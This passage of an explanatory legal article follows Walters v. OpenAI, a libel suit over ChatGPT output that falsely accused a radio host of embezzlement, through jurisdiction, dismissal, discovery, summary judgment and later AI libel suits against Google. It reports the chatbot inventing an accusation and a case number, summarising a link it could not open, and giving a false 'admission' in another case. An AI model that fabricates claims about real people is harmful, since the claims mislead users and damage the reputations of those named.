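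Once someone tells the company about a specific false accusation, however, staff could add a filter that checks the model's output and blocks that accusation. Volokh accepted that such filters would sometimes miss the accusation and sometimes block legitimate output, and asked only that the company take reasonable steps. If it did nothing and the accusation kept appearing, it would be acting with knowledge or recklessness. He compared this to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which the US Supreme Court found actual malice after a newspaper ignored tapes that could have cleared the plaintiff.

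Under this approach Walters' complaint looks weak. Riehl challenged the accusation by typing into ChatGPT, but Volokh's argument requires a person at the company to become aware of the problem. OpenAI also says the accusation did not reappear when Riehl and Walters repeated the prompt the next day.

Volokh's example also shows that OpenAI's argument was too broad. If a company can act with actual malice by ignoring a complaint about a specific output, then so can a company whose product is a language model. Under Georgia's lenient test, Walters could argue that discovery might uncover an earlier warning about him, or staff who had seen similar accusations. Nothing suggested that such evidence existed, but OpenAI had to show that he could not possibly introduce any, so its argument was better suited to summary judgment.

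The motion said even less about negligence, which would have been enough if Walters was a private person. OpenAI asserted only in passing that there had been no negligent act. Volokh suggested treating negligence claims like claims over careless product design, which would make the choices of OpenAI's engineers relevant and probably require expert evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy notes, however, that a private person who proves only negligence, on a matter of public concern, can recover only for proven harm, and Walters had not alleged a concrete loss.

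### Jurisdiction over OpenAI

Finally, OpenAI argued that a Georgia court had no power over a company formed in Delaware and based in California. Courts distinguish between specific jurisdiction, which covers claims connected to a company's activities in the state, and general jurisdiction, which covers any claim against the company, wherever the events took place.

On specific jurisdiction, OpenAI pointed out that neither it nor Riehl was in Georgia. Walters had used ChatGPT from Georgia, but his chat did not mention him. Georgia's statute on suing nonresidents also excludes defamation from its provision on wrongful acts committed in the state. Walters did not contest any of this. He relied entirely on general jurisdiction, because OpenAI had registered to do business in Georgia, with an address in Gwinnett County.

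The leading Georgia decision, *Cooper Tire & Rubber Company v. McCall* (2021), began in the same county, where a Florida resident sued a tyre company incorporated in Delaware and based in Ohio over an accident on a Florida road. Justice Shawn LaGrua wrote for the Georgia Supreme Court that the suit could proceed because the company had registered in Georgia. The court had adopted this rule in 1992. LaGrua acknowledged that it was "in tension" with recent US Supreme Court decisions, but kept it because the US Supreme Court had in 1917 approved jurisdiction based on registration and had never overruled that decision.

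In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a similar Pennsylvania rule, under which a company accepts general jurisdiction by registering. The decision appears to help Walters, but OpenAI argued that it undermined *Cooper Tire*. Pennsylvania's rule is explicit in its statute, while Georgia's comes from court decisions. OpenAI relied in particular on a separate opinion by Justice Samuel Alito and argued that the statute itself should give companies notice.

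The Supreme Court has not settled this question. It refused to review *Cooper Tire* three days after *Mallory*, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. McCall*, but a refusal is not a ruling on who is right. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Samsung Electronics America asks the court to strike down Georgia's rule for the same reason OpenAI gave. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Samsung Electronics America, Inc., Petitioner v. Jordan Brewer* (2026), shows that the court requested a response from the other side in August 2026 and later extended the deadline to 14 October. Samsung has a more sympathetic case than OpenAI had, because it registered in 1985, before the Georgia court adopted the rule. OpenAI, founded in 2015, could have known about the rule before it registered.

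Walters wrongly told Cason that OpenAI had ignored *Cooper Tire*, which OpenAI's memorandum discusses. Walters was right that the decision was binding, since a Georgia trial judge must follow the Georgia Supreme Court. OpenAI did not really expect to win on jurisdiction at this stage. It wrote that it was challenging jurisdiction "in order to preserve the issue" for appeal, and Walters replied that it was free to do so.

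## The order of January 2024 and how the case ended

OpenAI and Walters argued the motion before Cason on 6 December 2023. The clerk's office stamped her order at 2:24 pm on 11 January 2024. Some accounts give 12 January, probably because news reports such as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* (2024) appeared that day, but the Law360 report correctly dated the order to Thursday the 11th.

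Cason gave the filing dates of the motion and of Walters' brief, noted that both sides' lawyers had appeared, and denied the motion after "reviewing the file and applicable law". She did not mention any case, any element of libel or any fact from the chat.

### What the denial implied

Cason let the case proceed, so she must have found OpenAI's arguments on defamatory meaning, publication and jurisdiction insufficient at that stage. Accepting any one of them would have ended the case. Under notice pleading, her ruling meant only that Walters' claim was not hopeless on its face.

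The order does not show that the judge accepted Walters' view of any element. She could have doubted that Riehl believed the accusation and still wanted him questioned under oath. She could have thought Walters was a public figure and left actual malice for discovery. She had little choice on jurisdiction because *Cooper Tire* bound her.

The denial may show slightly more about Cason's view of publication. On that issue, OpenAI relied on its terms of use and on *Murray*, both of which she could read without discovery, so she was probably not convinced that ChatGPT's answers to its users can never be publications. But she might instead have found the question novel and wanted evidence about how ChatGPT works.

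The Volokh Conspiracy noted that many state courts rule without a detailed explanation. It presumed that Cason had agreed with much of Walters' brief, and printed a long excerpt from it. That presumption is reasonable for Walters' general point that OpenAI's objections belonged in discovery, but weaker for his arguments on the individual elements of libel, several of which Cason rejected the following year.

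The order has no force as precedent, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts and this one gave no reasoning for another judge to follow. It also did not commit Cason to a view of the merits, and Cason could still grant OpenAI summary judgment later. In practice, the order allowed Walters to seek documents and testimony from OpenAI, and the company had to keep defending the case or settle it.

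### How commentators received the order

Reporters were mostly careful about the order's missing reasons. MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reported that Cason had not explained the ruling. Lawyers treated the order as a warning. In *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Brown and Hummel (2024) advised companies to keep in mind that hallucinations may create liability. That caution was fair because Cason had declined to rule out such liability.

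Bloomberg Law wrote in 2025 that Walters' suit appeared to be the first to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. The closest rival is *Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in federal court in Maryland in July 2023, a month after Walters' suit. Jeffery Battle sued because AI-generated text in Microsoft's Bing search engine had confused him with a man of nearly the same name who had been convicted of conspiring to wage war against the United States. In October 2024 the judge sent the dispute to arbitration without deciding whether Battle had a good libel claim.

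Walters therefore seems to have been the first person to sue over false output from generative AI, and the first to get such a suit past a motion to dismiss. The bar applicants in *Murray* had sued over false output from conventional software years earlier, and their case reached summary judgment.

### What discovery produced

Discovery was complete by 14 November 2024, when OpenAI moved for summary judgment. Lawyers had already questioned Riehl, Walters and Gottlieb under oath. Cason sealed parts of the record four days after the motion and unsealed them in April 2025 at the request of the Technology Law and Policy Clinic at New York University. Neither party opposed the request, according to the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Unsealing Records* (2025).

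#### Riehl's testimony

Riehl was the only person who read ChatGPT's accusation before it had been checked, and both sides quoted his deposition. OpenAI emphasised how quickly he noticed that something was wrong. He knew at once that the embezzlement summary was "not what the document is about" and that Walters had never managed the foundation's money. He searched online for accusations against Walters and found none, and the case number ChatGPT had supplied belonged to an unrelated case. He had received "flat-out fictional" answers from ChatGPT before. In an email to Gottlieb that day, he called the output "this crazy reply".

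Walters quoted other parts of the same deposition. Riehl had found the output "very convincing" and testified, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He consulted his business partner, Brian Johnson, who agreed that the accusation could be true and suggested asking Gottlieb. Riehl testified that he did not know the accusation was false until Gottlieb told him. ChatGPT's later replies had also convinced him that it had internet access.

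These accounts are easier to reconcile than the briefs suggest. Riehl knew that the output did not describe the Ferguson complaint, but for a time he suspected that it described another lawsuit that ChatGPT had found in files the public could not access. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user could have read the output that way and that Walters had never pleaded such a theory.

That does not establish what Riehl himself believed. His suspicion is hard to reconcile with his knowledge that Walters had never been treasurer. But Cason had to view the evidence in Walters' favour, and someone who suspects a friend of embezzlement has understood the text as an accusation.

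#### OpenAI's expert and Walters' concession

OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, reported that all the major language models can hallucinate. He wrote that OpenAI had made extensive efforts to reduce the problem by training its models on enormous amounts of data and then fine-tuning them according to people's judgements of their answers. He considered it nearly impossible to predict and prevent every error, and said developers could not feasibly check the accuracy of each answer as the model generated it.

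Walters had no expert of his own. He cited White's report as proof that OpenAI knew ChatGPT fabricated facts.

The New York University clinic instead urged Cason to ask whether OpenAI could have prevented the false output with a different design, according to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025). This approach resembles Volokh's idea of treating negligence as a question of product design. It also suited the facts, because ChatGPT had at first declined to summarise a link it could not open, and Walters could have asked why it did not do the same in later replies. Walters did not take up the idea in his own brief, filed less than a month after the clinic's.

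Walters' deposition hurt his case most. When OpenAI's lawyer said that Walters was not claiming to have been harmed, Walters answered, "That is correct." Nobody had suggested to him that they thought he was a defendant in such a case or had been accused of embezzlement. He had not asked OpenAI for a retraction. He had celebrated the "massive publicity" from the lawsuit in text messages, and he admitted under questioning that it had probably drawn interest to his radio shows.

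### The judgment of 19 May 2025

Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each sufficient on its own: the output had no defamatory meaning, Walters had not proved fault, and he could not recover damages.

#### Defamatory meaning

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters. According to Dickstein and Petersen's case summary *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C.* (2025), written for the law firm Loeb & Loeb, she relied on ChatGPT's statements to Riehl that it could not access the internet and had a knowledge cutoff, and on several disclaimers OpenAI had published. She also relied on Riehl's admission that his knowledge of the lawsuit and his later research had shown him that the output was false. In a passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed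 the output "without attempting to verify it".

Walters had argued that disclaimers were not enough, citing *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), a Georgia Court of Appeals decision about a book labelled as fiction. He added that people expect facts from a research tool. He also distinguished the cases OpenAI cited on cautionary language. In one, the defendant had predicted that an accounting audit "should prove" fraud, whereas ChatGPT had described the case against Walters as already filed.

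Cason's reasoning depends on what Riehl knew, so it does not establish that chatbot output can never be factual. Parts of it are questionable. Riehl learned of the knowledge cutoff only after he had read the accusation, so it could not have affected his first reading. Sensible people also try to verify most shocking accusations before believing them, whether they come from a newspaper or a neighbour. If a listener's wish to verify were enough to remove defamatory meaning, a speaker could avoid liability by choosing careful listeners. The ruling's more persuasive point is that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the document.

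#### Negligence and actual malice

Under Georgia law, courts judge negligence in a libel case by what a reasonable publisher in the defendant's position would have done. Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of that standard or of OpenAI's failure to meet it. Walters claimed in his brief that OpenAI had not denied being negligent, although OpenAI's brief had a section on the subject.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, meaning liability however careful the company had been. A developer would then be liable for a language model's mistakes simply because it operated the model. This reasoning defeats Walters' broad theory, but it leaves room for a plaintiff who can show that a specific, affordable change would have prevented the error.

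She also held that Walters was a public figure at least on the subject of gun rights. Walters had objected that the relevant controversy was about embezzlement at the foundation, and that the controversy did not exist until ChatGPT invented it. He compared it to the Enron scandal, which involved an energy company but was about fraud. OpenAI again relied on the broad subject of gun-rights advocacy and pointed out that Walters had discussed the Ferguson suit on his show.

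Walters had a good argument here, since under the Georgia cases he cited, the controversy must exist before the defamatory statement. But his claim would still have failed if he had won this point, because he had not proved even negligence.

Walters argued that OpenAI's warnings showed actual malice, because a company that constantly tells users its product may be wrong knows that it is circulating falsehoods. Cason saw evidence of care in the same warnings and in White's unrebutted testimony about OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors.

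Her argument was stronger, because a general warning does not establish the awareness that recklessness requires. Walters might have had a better case if he had focused on links, since a model without internet access is very likely to produce a false summary of a linked page. Evidence that OpenAI's staff knew about this problem and ignored it would have come closer to showing recklessness, but he presented none.

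#### Damages

Walters had no evidence of a specific loss, so he asked for presumed damages, which require no proof of harm. A plaintiff must show actual malice to get them if the statement involved a matter of public concern, so Walters argued that ChatGPT's statement did not. He relied on *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without actual malice. That case involved a false credit report sent to five subscribers, while ChatGPT's accusation had gone to only one person.

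Cason held that the accusation involved a matter of public concern. She added that Walters' admission that he had suffered no damage rebutted any presumption of harm.

Another reason punitive damages failed was that Georgia requires a libel plaintiff to request a correction or retraction first, and Walters had not done so. He argued that a request would have been futile because Riehl already knew the truth and OpenAI could not use a later chat to retract what ChatGPT had produced in an earlier one. But a request would have given OpenAI's staff the specific notice that Volokh's theory of actual malice requires.

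#### Publication and the absence of an appeal

The judgment did not decide whether ChatGPT's answer to Riehl was a publication. OpenAI had reduced its argument on this point to the last footnote of its brief, where it told Cason that she did not need to decide it. Gibson Dunn, one of the company's law firms, announced that she had adopted "all our arguments", but the arguments it listed were about defamatory meaning, fault and damages. Cason compared OpenAI to a "reasonable publisher" when discussing negligence, but that is the usual wording of the Georgia standard, not a ruling on publication.

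Walters does not appear to have appealed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, looked back at the case after a year and did not mention an appeal. She thought one of the hardest questions still open was who counts as the publisher of AI output.

Commentators disagreed about how much can be learned from the judgment. Goldman thought the case so weak that it offered only "limited insights", and wrote that Walters should have dropped it as soon as he admitted that he had suffered no damages. He added that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such suits will fail. He was wary of the negligence ruling because OpenAI, as the leading company, largely sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. In a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Clay Calvert defended the outcome, arguing that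 it encourages AI companies to be open about their products' faults.

### Later AI libel suits

At least two later plaintiffs have also got past the pleadings. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware over 22 false outputs, many of them accusing him of sexual assault or other crimes. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026 and, unlike Cason in 2024, gave detailed reasons. Delaware also follows notice pleading, so Judge Adams asked only whether Starbuck could possibly succeed. Google relied on Cason's 2025 judgment, but Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after discovery had shown which warnings Riehl received. Starbuck also alleged that he had written to Google's legal department twice before the outputs appeared, whereas Walters had not alerted anyone at OpenAI. More surprisingly, Adams let Starbuck rely on a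 chatbot's "admission" that Google had designed it to damage people like him, a theory that Calvert (2026) highlighted in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. The letters are much better evidence, because a language model can invent a confession.

James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. A federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, kept appearing in the summaries long after he told Google they were wrong.

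*Wolf River Electric v. Google* does not appear to have produced a ruling on the pleadings. The company sued in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts because of a supposed lawsuit by the state's attorney general, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had removed it too late. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this claim as considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and alleges specific losses, including a cancelled $150,000 contract.
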